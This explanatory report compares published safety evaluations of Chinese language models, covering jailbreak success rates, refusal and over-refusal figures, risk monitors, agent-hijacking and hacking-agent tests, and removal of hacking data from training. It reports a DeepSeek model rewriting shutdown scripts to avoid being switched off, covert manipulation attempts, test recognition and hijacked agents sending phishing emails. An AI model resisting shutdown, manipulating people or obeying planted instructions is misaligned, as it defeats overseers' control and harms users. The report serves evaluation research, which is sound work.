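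The size of the gap also depends on the grader. Yang and colleagues ran seven automated safety classifiers over the answers to the disguised prompts, and the best recognised only 63.5% of the unsafe ones. Meta's widely used Llama Guard 4 recognised 43.1% and wrongly flagged 8.1% of the safe ones. If it made those errors equally often on every model, it would have flagged about 18.7% of Kimi K2.5's answers as unsafe and 12.2% of Qwen3.5's. Kimi K2.5 would still have had the higher rate, but the gap would have shrunk from 18 percentage points to about six.

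### Refusing often does not guarantee safety

Kimi K2.5 refused almost three times as often as DeepSeek V3.2 in C-SafeQA, but it also gave more unsafe answers. A model can respond safely without refusing, for example by arguing against a harmful claim or explaining the danger. About 65% of DeepSeek's answers were safe and contained no refusal phrase, compared with about 42% of Kimi's.

Most of the advantage that MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5 have over DeepSeek V3.2 comes from refusing more. When safe refusals are excluded, 27% of the remaining answers from both DeepSeek and MiniMax were unsafe, compared with 24% from Qwen. Kimi's share was 40%, so it too often failed to refuse when it needed to.

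Yang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but an answer that contains one isn't necessarily safe. The totals imply that roughly 200 or more of Kimi's answers contained a stock phrase but were not graded "safe". The search may also have missed politely worded refusals, so the refusal rates are approximate.

C-SafeQA's "over-refusal" figures, 53.2% for Qwen3.5 and 52.2% for MiniMax M2.5, are the shares of answers that were safe and contained a refusal phrase. The test contains only risky prompts, so these figures cannot show whether either model refuses too much in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues warn against reading them as true over-refusal.

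*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models for use in schools. It gave nine models 1,000 safety items, including 250 requests that a model should refuse, 250 harmless requests that look sensitive but should get a normal answer, and 100 role-play jailbreaks. It reports a score out of 100 for each group.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless ones | Resisting jailbreaks |
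|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.0 | 100 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.7 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 61.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Three American models | 39.5–50.4 | 100 | 54.2–100 |

GLM and DeepSeek refused nearly everything they should have and still answered the harmless questions, so their high refusal rates do not come from blanket caution. But they were much easier to jailbreak than Doubao, which refused far less. Like Doubao, two of the three American models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had low refusal scores but resisted jailbreaks well, scoring 100 and 90.2 under attack. The third, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only 54.2.

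Part of the refusal gap between Chinese and American models reflects politics. The requests that models are expected to refuse include political topics, such as Chinese state governance, "core values", ethnicity and religion, as well as privacy violations, crime and dangerous instructions. The gap was 28.9 points larger on the political topics (95% interval 18.8 to 38.5). Chinese models also refused more of the other harmful requests, so censorship does not explain the whole gap.

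The jailbreak scores come from only 100 prompts, which is enough to separate GLM-5.1 from DeepSeek V4 Pro but not from V4 Flash. Jiang and colleagues also graded the responses with fixed checks instead of a judging model, and such checks can miss a response that is neither a clear refusal nor real help.

### A risk monitor and a set of official grades

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to track models over time, whereas the tests so far each took one measurement. Its report for the third quarter of that year covered 15 developers and four kinds of risk: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. The platform gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index.

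In the report, the risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax for hacking, biology and chemistry spiked early and then declined over later releases. The decline is encouraging, but a risk index measures safeguards only indirectly. It can fall because a new model refuses more or because it is less capable in that area.

For its monitor, Concordia AI ran StrongREJECT with 31 kinds of jailbreak, on a scale where a higher score means stronger safeguards. About 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families scored above 80 consistently, so no Chinese family did. Safeguards were even weaker in biology, where only 15% of models refused more than four fifths of one set of harmful questions and 35% refused less than one fifth.

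Later editions report both better safeguards and higher risk. In May 2026 *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, and in August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true, because capability can grow faster than safeguards improve. The higher indices do not show that the earlier declines at DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax have reversed, since the new version may also measure risk differently.

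DeepSeek, one of the developers Concordia AI monitors, commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. According to Concordia AI, the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review or change the findings. The monitor reports described here came out before that assessment.

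The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese state body, graded 15 models in July 2025: two from DeepSeek, nine from Qwen and four from GLM. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that one model was graded "controllable risk", three "low risk" and nine "medium risk". The other two presumably received a higher-risk grade.

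CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models, so its grades can't be used to rank the three families. But only four models did better than "medium", so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been graded medium or worse.

### Why Kimi K2.5 is near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of another

Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 are the only models in both large tests, and their order reverses between the two. In ForesightSafety Bench, jailbreaks worked on Kimi 0.7% of the time and on DeepSeek 9.6%. In C-SafeQA, Kimi answered disguised prompts unsafely 30.1% of the time and DeepSeek 24.9%.

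C-SafeQA's wider range of attacks is an obvious explanation, but it is not sufficient. One role-play jailbreak appears in both tests. In C-SafeQA it succeeded against Kimi K2.5 in 59.6% of cases. In ForesightSafety Bench, Kimi gave only 11 unsafe answers to all five jailbreaks together. Even if this one jailbreak caused all 11, its success rate over 300 requests would be

$$\frac{11}{300} \approx 3.7\%$$

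The wording of the jailbreak may differ between the tests, but something else probably contributes to a gap this large.

C-SafeQA's broad definition of "unsafe" raises the rates of all four models, but it doesn't explain why Kimi comes last, because Kimi is also last when only answers of practical use count. Language could be part of the explanation, since C-SafeQA is in Chinese and ForesightSafety Bench drew its general requests largely from English-language sets. A model may have learned to recognise a well-known jailbreak in one language but not in another.

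Differences in how the testers ran the model are at least as likely a cause. Yang and colleagues used Kimi's instant mode, in which it answers without reasoning first, and ran the weights without a filter. Tong and colleagues don't say which mode they used or where the model was hosted. If they had reasoning switched on, Kimi could have detected the jailbreak before answering. If they sent the requests through Moonshot's own service, a filter might have caught some of them, as seems to have happened in Agarwal's audit of the later Kimi K3.

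Running the same jailbreaks on the downloaded weights, with reasoning on and off, would show how much each factor contributes. Until someone does that, the C-SafeQA result is the better guide to what a downloaded copy allows, because anyone who runs the weights privately can switch off the reasoning and has no filter to get past. The 0.7% may still fairly describe what a customer of a hosted service would encounter with old, familiar jailbreaks.

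### Which orderings survive a change of test

The most consistent result is that GLM holds up better than DeepSeek under attack. GLM-4.7 had lower failure rates than DeepSeek V3.2 on jailbroken requests about general misuse, industry and the environment, and on the mass-harm scenarios. GLM-5.1 scored well above DeepSeek V4 Pro on ELBench's jailbreaks, though only slightly above V4 Flash. GLM also led in an older comparison on AIR-Bench, a Stanford safety test on which 1 is the best possible score. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.55 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.48, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit. On plain requests, however, GLM-4.7 failed slightly more often than V3.2.

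Qwen also tends to do better than DeepSeek, though with more exceptions. Qwen3-235B scored 0.79 on AIR-Bench, far above DeepSeek R1, and Qwen3.5's unsafe rate in C-SafeQA was less than half of DeepSeek V3.2's. In ForesightSafety Bench, Qwen3-235B and V3.2 were level on general misuse. Qwen did better on science, industry and mass harm, but worse on jailbroken environmental requests, at 16.6% against V3.2's 10.4%. These results cover only large Qwen models.

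It is still unclear whether Kimi's safeguards hold better than DeepSeek's. A comparison by the cloud company Ubicloud favours Kimi, which effectively tied with Claude on an average of five safety scores, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9 out of 100. But Ubicloud is not a specialist safety tester, and its jailbreak test reused attacks that others had published. Three of the four models tested resisted all of them, so the test could not have revealed the kind of weakness that C-SafeQA found in Kimi K2.5.

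In the one study that tested both Kimi releases, K2.5 failed less often than K2 under every set of jailbreaks and on the mass-harm scenarios. DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale was the weakest Chinese model under every set of jailbreaks, but the ordinary V3.2 did slightly worse on the mass-harm scenarios.

MiniMax has the least test evidence. M2.5 scored close to Qwen3.5 on C-SafeQA, and MiniMax's risk index fell in the early monitor, but neither ForesightSafety Bench nor ELBench ranked a MiniMax model. Its good result therefore depends mainly on one Chinese-language test, run with reasoning switched off.

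## DeepSeek from R1 to V4 Pro

Public tests of DeepSeek's safeguards run from January 2025 to November 2026, but no tester used the same attacks throughout. A change in scores between reports may therefore come from the model, the test or both. The best evidence about the model itself comes from a Chinese team that put the same 96 queries to several releases, and from FAR.AI, which tried a jailbreak written for V3.2 on V4 Pro.

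### R1 and the search for a jailbreak

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published an early attack test of the model. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request, and people helped check the results. The program found jailbreaks for all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50.

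The attack succeeded on all 50 requests, so the 95% interval for its true success rate against R1 runs from about 93% to 100%. This small sample was enough to show that R1 offered almost no protection against the attack, but it was less useful for ranking R1 against other models. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reports a 26% success rate against OpenAI's o1-preview, and SecurityWeek reports rates between 36% and 96% for the remaining models. A 96% rate is 48 of 50 requests, so the next-weakest model blocked only two more than R1.

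According to Cisco, the test used 50 harmful requests, and the program counted each as a success if it found a jailbreak that worked. Dyos instead describes the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts. Cisco's method is harder for a model than a test with one fixed jailbreak, since a model that resists most attempts may still fail on one. The researchers also used the models' least random setting, so R1's failures are unlikely to come from repeating the same prompt until it happened to work.

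Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have compromised R1's safety. Cisco's test can't show whether this is true, because the researchers had no version of R1 trained differently for comparison. DeepSeek may simply have put little work into refusals.

A few months later, *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Wu, Li and Ni, 2025) compared DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under seven kinds of attack, again using HarmBench. DeepSeek's models resisted some automated attacks fairly well but did notably worse against human-written jailbreaks. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent. A test using only one of these kinds of attack could have made DeepSeek look either robust or weak, depending on which was chosen.

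Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. They think harmful requests often end up in subnetworks with too little safety training. This is possible, but the DeepSeek and GPT models also differ in training data, refusal training and developers' priorities, and a comparison of two families can't separate these causes. Wu and colleagues' finding of partial robustness doesn't contradict Cisco's 100%, because one of their automated attacks was a version of an older method from the same Cisco team, which describes its attack on R1 as more capable than that earlier work.

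### CAISI's evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

In September 2025 CAISI published results for three DeepSeek releases: the original R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1 from August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

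TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. These don't quite match NIST's figures and may come from a different breakdown of the results, but the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is about as large. TechRepublic also says CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. CAISI can't have done this with GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are private, so their developers' filters may again account for part of the gap.

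V3.1 was the newest of the three DeepSeek models, but it did no better than R1-0528. The difference can't have been large, because a score worse than 94% could be at most six points higher. With every score so close to the maximum, the test could not have detected a modest improvement. V3.1 might have learned to resist many weaker jailbreaks and still have failed against this one.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. A ratio alone does not give the size of the risk, though it does set a limit. No rate can exceed 100%, so if the ratio compares two average rates, the American average was at most

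$$\frac{100\%}{12} \approx 8.3\%$$

The DeepSeek rate could have been anywhere from a few per cent, had the American one been tiny, up to 100%.

### The same 96 queries across releases

The FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, tested reasoning models from several developers for its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). The safety tests included 96 jailbreak queries based on StrongREJECT. Four of the results are for DeepSeek models. V3-0324, from March 2025, answers without reasoning first, R1-0528 always reasons first, and V3.1 can do either.

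| Model | Attack success | Out of 96 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 66.7% | 64 | 57–75% |
| R1-0528 | 39.6% | 38 | 30–50% |
| V3.1, no reasoning | 34.4% | 33 | 26–44% |
| V3.1, reasoning | 25.0% | 24 | 17–35% |

The counts and intervals are calculated from the percentages, assuming each query counts once. The fall from V3-0324 to R1-0528 is too large to be due to chance. The difference between R1-0528 and V3.1 without reasoning is five queries, which could easily be noise. The FlagEval series agrees here with CAISI's evaluation, which also found no improvement between May and August 2025.

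Reasoning seems to have helped V3.1, which failed on nine fewer of the 96 queries with reasoning switched on. Both modes use the same weights, so extra refusal training can't be the cause. The difference is suggestive at best, but it runs against Cisco's suggestion that step-by-step reasoning in itself weakened R1's refusals. A developer can also train a reasoning model that refuses less, as shown by DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale, the long-reasoning variant that did so badly in ForesightSafety Bench.

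The *FlagEval Findings Report* treats harmful content in a model's reasoning separately from harmful final answers, because a model may work through dangerous details before it declines. A closed service can hide the reasoning from its users, but anyone who runs DeepSeek's weights can read all of it. If the 25.0% figure covers only final answers, it may understate how much harmful content V3.1 produces.

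The choice of hosts makes DeepSeek's releases harder to compare. The team used official services for most developers, but used both the official service and outside hosts for DeepSeek because V3.1 had replaced V3 and R1 on DeepSeek's own service. If the older models ran elsewhere and DeepSeek filtered some requests to V3.1, the filter would account for part of the difference between them. Hosting is less likely to explain the fall from V3-0324 to R1-0528, since DeepSeek withdrew both models at the same time, and even less likely to explain any difference between the two V3.1 results.

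### How 94% and 39.6% can both be right

CAISI and the FlagEval team both tested R1-0528 in the second half of 2025, and CAISI's attack success rate was more than twice FlagEval's. Both figures could be right. CAISI reported the result for one technique that worked very well on the model, while FlagEval reported an average over 96 queries, which can be low even when one jailbreak almost always succeeds.

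Suppose that a share $w$ of the 96 queries used a jailbreak as effective as CAISI's, and that the others worked one time in ten. The average would match the FlagEval result if

$$0.94\,w + 0.10\,(1-w) = 0.396$$

which gives $w \approx 0.35$. A set in which about a third of the queries were that effective would thus produce a rate near 40%, from a model that one known jailbreak defeats 94% of the time. The 10% is invented for the example, and the real mix may be quite different.

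The grading criteria may also have differed. NIST's figure is the share of malicious requests that R1-0528 "responded to". For its safety analysis, the FlagEval team used a stricter test, asking a grading model whether the answer held enough detail for harmful activity, so an evasive or useless answer would not count. CAISI also ran the weights without a host's filter, while the FlagEval team sent its queries to hosted copies.

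The falling series shows that DeepSeek's models became harder to misuse with an arbitrary jailbreak during 2025. The 94% applies to someone who looks up a jailbreak that works. That figure matters more for deliberate misuse, because published jailbreaks spread quickly. The falling series is still relevant to people who try once or twice and give up.

### V4 Pro in April 2026

DeepSeek released the preview of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. CAISI evaluated it that month, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports only capability and cost results, so the 2025 jailbreak and hijacking figures have no direct update. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* filled part of this gap on 11 May. FAR.AI sent V4 Pro requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but attacks succeeded in 98 to 100% of attempts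 in every subject area.

FAR.AI used three attacks, none of which required expertise in machine learning. One succeeded every time and the other two 99.6% of the time, averaged over the subject areas. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's work. The quickest also required the least access, only the ability to send the model a message.

That quickest attack was the public jailbreak for DeepSeek V3.2, which FAR.AI reused unchanged. This makes it the cleanest comparison between two DeepSeek releases, although FAR.AI reports no success rate for V3.2. DeepSeek had months to train V4 Pro against an attack that was circulating on social media, and either it did not try or the training failed. V4 Pro's perfect record on direct requests is therefore weak evidence of how it handles the same requests in disguise.

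The answers were also detailed. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks often lower the quality of answers, but FAR.AI reported that V4 Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding. An attacker would therefore have had nearly the full use of a model that NIST described as the most capable Chinese one CAISI had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. This made a success rate near 100% more serious for V4 Pro than for R1, a much weaker model.

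FAR.AI tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API, so its results describe a hosted service as well as the weights. Any filters DeepSeek ran on the API in May 2026 stopped almost none of the attacks. FAR.AI does not report the number of requests in each subject area, so the margin of error on the 98 to 100% result is unclear. Even with only a few dozen requests per area, the true rate would be very high.

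### The commissioned assessment of V4 Pro 0813

The official version of V4 Pro followed on 13 August. In late November Concordia AI published the assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Of these, 16 tested what the model can do, 13 tested how it tends to behave, including its willingness to assist with dangerous uses, and 7 tested how it withstands attacks. They covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Concordia AI compared the model with the April preview, which it calls V4 Pro 0424, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

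#### Capabilities

V4 Pro 0813 ranked below the strongest closed and open-weight models in all five areas. The main misuse concerns were hacking and biology. The model can help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, and it struggled with long chains of offensive steps, according to Le Monde Informatique. In biology, it beat human reference scores on some tests and may help with dual-use work such as solving laboratory problems or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The evaluators did not conclude that it could assist with every stage of making a biological weapon. It has substantial chemistry knowledge but was not the best of the tested models on hazardous compounds.

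#### Results under attack

Concordia AI used adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker adjusts the attempt to the model instead of following a fixed script. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Concordia AI also tested the model with and without system-level safeguards, which it calls guardrails. The guardrails raised the scores under attack by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, and helped most in biology.

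In the area where the filters helped least, they restored 18.2 points, after the attack had lowered the score by at least 40 or so. If both figures use the same scale and starting point, the model with filters on was still, by a rough estimate, more than 20 points below its normal score there. In biology, the filters restored 47.3 points, so the score may have recovered almost completely if its fall was one of the smaller ones.

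A fall in points depends on the model's starting score, so it can't be read as an attack success rate. A model that falls from 95 without attacks and one that falls from 70 may both end at 30, but the second would appear sturdier if one looked only at the fall, although it started out less safe. In FAR.AI's test of the preview, direct requests never succeeded and attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, which would be a fall of 98 points or more on a comparable scale. The smaller falls of 0813 may not reflect progress, because FAR.AI and Concordia AI used different requests, attacks and graders, and any of these could account for the difference.

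V4 Pro 0813 broke safety rules much more often without filters than with them. With filters, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the assessment. This applies only where a host runs such filters, and DeepSeek's own interface may not run them by default.

#### Comparison with the April preview

Concordia AI found that safety had "improved substantially" since the preview, and *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that the August version was much safer than April's. The most specific published findings concern manipulation. V4 Pro 0813 was much more inclined than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less so than the other models. Its attempts at covert manipulation were also easier to spot, a loss of ability that lowers the risk without any change in the safeguards.

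Concordia AI's summary reports how far jailbreaks lowered the August model's scores but gives no matching figure for the preview. The overall improvement could therefore come mostly from better behaviour in ordinary use. Concordia AI's wording also suggests this, because it contrasts the improvement with "weaker protection against deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards". Stan reports that Concordia AI warns that skilled attackers can get around the safeguards on which the gains depend.

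In tests without filters, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, and filters cut this to 12%. The model often appeared to recognise such tests, so Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results. These tests concern the model's own conduct more than its willingness to help a criminal, as do those that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran on V4.1 Flash-1017, a DeepSeek model from October 2026. That model did better than earlier V4 systems in several scenarios, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The 34 evaluations covered matters such as exceeding instructions and evading oversight, so they don't add to the evidence on jailbreaks.

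#### Terms of independence

According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek paid a fixed fee, did not review the findings, and had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests. Stan reports that DeepSeek also gave up any right to block the findings. The public account of these terms comes from Concordia AI. DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment from the *South China Morning Post*, which reported the story.

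A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can still influence the result, because the evaluator may hope for more work. But the report was probably not softened much, since a company would not choose to advertise a fall of up to 65 points under attack or a 40% rate of resisting shutdown. Fangcun AI, which took no money or free computing from DeepSeek, also found a newer model safer than its predecessors but with serious gaps. This mildly supports Concordia AI's overall findings, though not its jailbreak figures.

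Concordia AI tested the model as a black box, sending it inputs through an interface and studying the outputs. It also checked whether the model might have seen test questions in training, and read the logs for signs that the model had recognised a test or taken a shortcut. Like other tests of unmodified models, this gives only a lower limit on the misuse that a downloaded copy allows.

### Direct refusal and jailbreak resistance since R1

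DeepSeek's recent models refuse direct requests well. V4 Pro declined all of FAR.AI's, and the earlier V3.2 failed on very few of those in ForesightSafety Bench and C-SafeQA. Comparing them with R1 is harder because Cisco's headline result and CAISI's 94% both come from jailbreaks. R1's low score on AIR-Bench suggests that it started out weak, but the newer models' results come from different tests. DeepSeek's handling of direct requests has probably improved since R1, but we don't know by how much.

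DeepSeek's record on jailbreaks is more mixed. Its models became more resistant in 2025 to the kind of queries in the FlagEval set, with most of the gain between V3-0324 and R1-0528. There is no sign of useful progress, up to the V4 Pro preview, against attackers who search for a jailbreak or pick a proven one. Such attacks succeeded 100% of the time against R1, 94% against R1-0528 and 98 to 100% against the preview. The attacks differed, so these figures don't form a trend, and the slightly lower rate for R1-0528 is not meaningful. In each case, an attack that took few resources defeated almost every refusal.

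V4 Pro 0813 may have broken the pattern. It is safer than the preview overall, and filters make it considerably harder to jailbreak, but the published findings don't establish that its trained refusals withstand attacks better than the preview's did. It would be fairly easy to test this by running FAR.AI's three attacks on the August weights, with the same requests and grader and no filter. DeepSeek has now committed to part of this. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's risk policy of 3 December 2026 requires tests without service-side filters for every model it intends to open-source.

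## Kimi from K2 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, followed by K2 Thinking, K2.5, K3 and, in October 2026, K3.1 Pro. Outside testers have published safeguard results for all of them except, it seems, K2 Thinking. No attack appears in every test, so it is as hard to find a trend in Kimi's results as in DeepSeek's. In one unusual experiment, Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro with and without material about hacking and published both scores.

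### Early tests of K2

SplxAI, which sells AI security tools, tested K2 within six days of its release and published the results in *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025). It ran the model with no system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation), with an ordinary one, and with one that SplxAI's own product had rewritten to resist attacks. K2's safety scores were 4.5%, 65.1% and 82.7%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39.7%, 99.2% and 98.8% under the same conditions.

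Taken literally, a safety score of 4.5% would mean that K2 almost never behaved safely, which is hard to reconcile with its failure on only 1.3% of plain harmful requests in ForesightSafety Bench. Without a system prompt, both models also scored 0% on SplxAI's third measure, "business alignment", presumably because they had not been given any company rules to follow. The lack of instructions may also explain part of K2's low safety score. The comparison with Claude is better evidence, since K2 scored lower on both safety and security under all three conditions. SplxAI also had a commercial interest in showing a large improvement from its own product.

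The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes Moonshot's own test, which compared K2 with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. Moonshot used Promptfoo, a tool that generates attack prompts and analyses the answers. The tool paired each subject, from hate speech to chemical and biological weapons, with each method of attack. Moonshot generated three prompts per pairing, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. With so few prompts, a model that resisted all six could still have a true failure rate of up to 39%, by the Wilson formula. Category averages use more prompts, but the "criminal" category combines chemical weapons with copyright violations. The comparison also set a low bar, because R1 had failed on all 50 of Cisco's requests earlier that year.

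### K2 Thinking and K2.5

CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks in one hacking test, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and both models solved 40.0% in another. CAISI reported results for capability and political censorship but none for jailbreaks or agent hijacking, so its evaluation does not show how readily the model would help a criminal.

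There is more evidence on K2.5, but it conflicts. The model almost completely resisted the old role-play jailbreaks in ForesightSafety Bench, yet it did worst of four models on disguised prompts in C-SafeQA. In April 2026, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned K2.5, altering its weights by training it further on examples they chose. This cost $500 and cut the model's refusal rate on HarmBench from 100% to 5%, according to a second-hand summary, Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* Even before fine-tuning, K2.5 refused fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did.

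If the summary is accurate, a perfect refusal score on the original weights gave almost no information about the altered ones.

### K3 as a hacking agent

Moonshot launched K3 on its own services on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model yet, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised to release the weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment published on 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 as an agent on offensive hacking tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or an attack on a network.

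The two institutes tested exploit development with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a scale that gives credit for intermediate steps. K3 never reached the final step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

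The network attack had 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and took place in a simulated company with about 20 machines. K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier than attacking a well-defended company. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone has given it access to the network.

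They do not report a refusal rate. Their finding does not show that K3's trained refusals are worse than those of American models, which also carried out the attacks when their filters were off.

UK AISI and CAISI do not say whether a filter was active when they used K3. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model, so a filter on the developer's service could not have affected the results. K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to complete a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, but it had no confirmed success in a harder set on real targets. Irregular measured skill and did not report a count of refusals, but K3 could not have completed a multi-stage attack if it had kept refusing.

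K3 does refuse some work as an agent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a model family from the Institute of Foundation Models that is separate from Kimi K2, included K3 as a comparison and gave each agent tools such as a browser, files and a coding environment. K3 fully refused 69.6% of 194 openly malicious requests (about 135). Over all 254 malicious tasks it fully refused 57.5% (about 146), so it fully refused only about 11 of the other 60, which included multi-turn attacks and attempts at agent hijacking. A low refusal rate is less alarming for hijacking, because an agent that ignores the planted instruction and finishes its user's job has done the right thing without refusing.

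### Why a technical task gets past a refusal

Developers teach refusals largely with examples of harmful requests, so models learn to react to signs of harm, such as a named victim or a criminal purpose. An exploit task has few of these signs. The agent receives source code, a note about a flaw and a program to run, and its goal is to make that program behave in a certain way. A company's security team might give an agent exactly the same files.

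Refusal also depends on whether the model is answering a chat question or working through a long task as an agent. A chat question gives it one obvious point at which to decline, while an agent mostly reads error messages, changes a script and runs it again, and each step looks like ordinary debugging. GLM-5.2 showed the same split between questions and tasks in CAISI's tests.

Moonshot's training may even discourage its models from refusing. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced part of that model's hacking skill to security exercises in its reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model for completing the task, so a refusal would have earned nothing. If K3's training included similar exercises, Moonshot was rewarding K3 in coding environments for work the model was supposed to refuse in chat.

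Training the model to refuse all such tasks would deny help to defenders as well as attackers, because the model cannot check who is asking. This happened to Hugging Face when American models declined to examine malicious code. A host can at least verify its customers and watch accounts for suspicious use, but nobody can do that for a private copy. That is a good reason for a developer of open weights to make the model less capable at these tasks.

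### Removing hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. As Moonshot scaled up this later training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text scattered through the mid-training data and to the security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training follows the first, broad training and uses more carefully selected text. By Maier's account, nobody had intended to train the model to hack, and the skill came with training on a broad range of coding data.

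Moonshot then removed security-related documents from the first stage and security-related exercises from the second, so the model no longer earns rewards for practising attacks. It kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot has published little about how it chose what to delete, but *Deep Ignorance* describes how such a filter can work for biology. A keyword search let through more than 90% of the documents without further checks. In the more precise version of the filter, a small classifier then selected which of the rest to discard. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

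Choosing what to filter out of training data is harder for hacking than for dangerous pathogens. Much of the text on pathogens is of little use to a model that writes business software, and *Deep Ignorance* found no loss of unrelated abilities after removing it. Moonshot wanted a strong coding model, and the skills needed to repair software flaws overlap with those needed to exploit them, so it had to keep a good deal of material that helps attackers.

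With less practice in turning flaws into working attacks, the model has to work out more of the attacks from its general knowledge of programming, so it should fail more often. Even a jailbreak that can overcome a trained refusal in a single message can't elicit a technique that the model hasn't learned and can't work out.

The drawback is that removal weakens the model for every user, so a hospital checking its own systems gets the same model as a criminal. Removal also doesn't make the model refuse requests. K3.1 Pro may attempt an attack as often as an unfiltered version would but succeed less often, so a test that counts refusals would not detect this safeguard.

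### Moonshot's figures

Moonshot measured the effect using a private test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to run code of its choice on the target with the usual defences switched on. Maier gives the scores for the two versions of K3.1 Pro, each with three attempts per task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for K3 and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open model.

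| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
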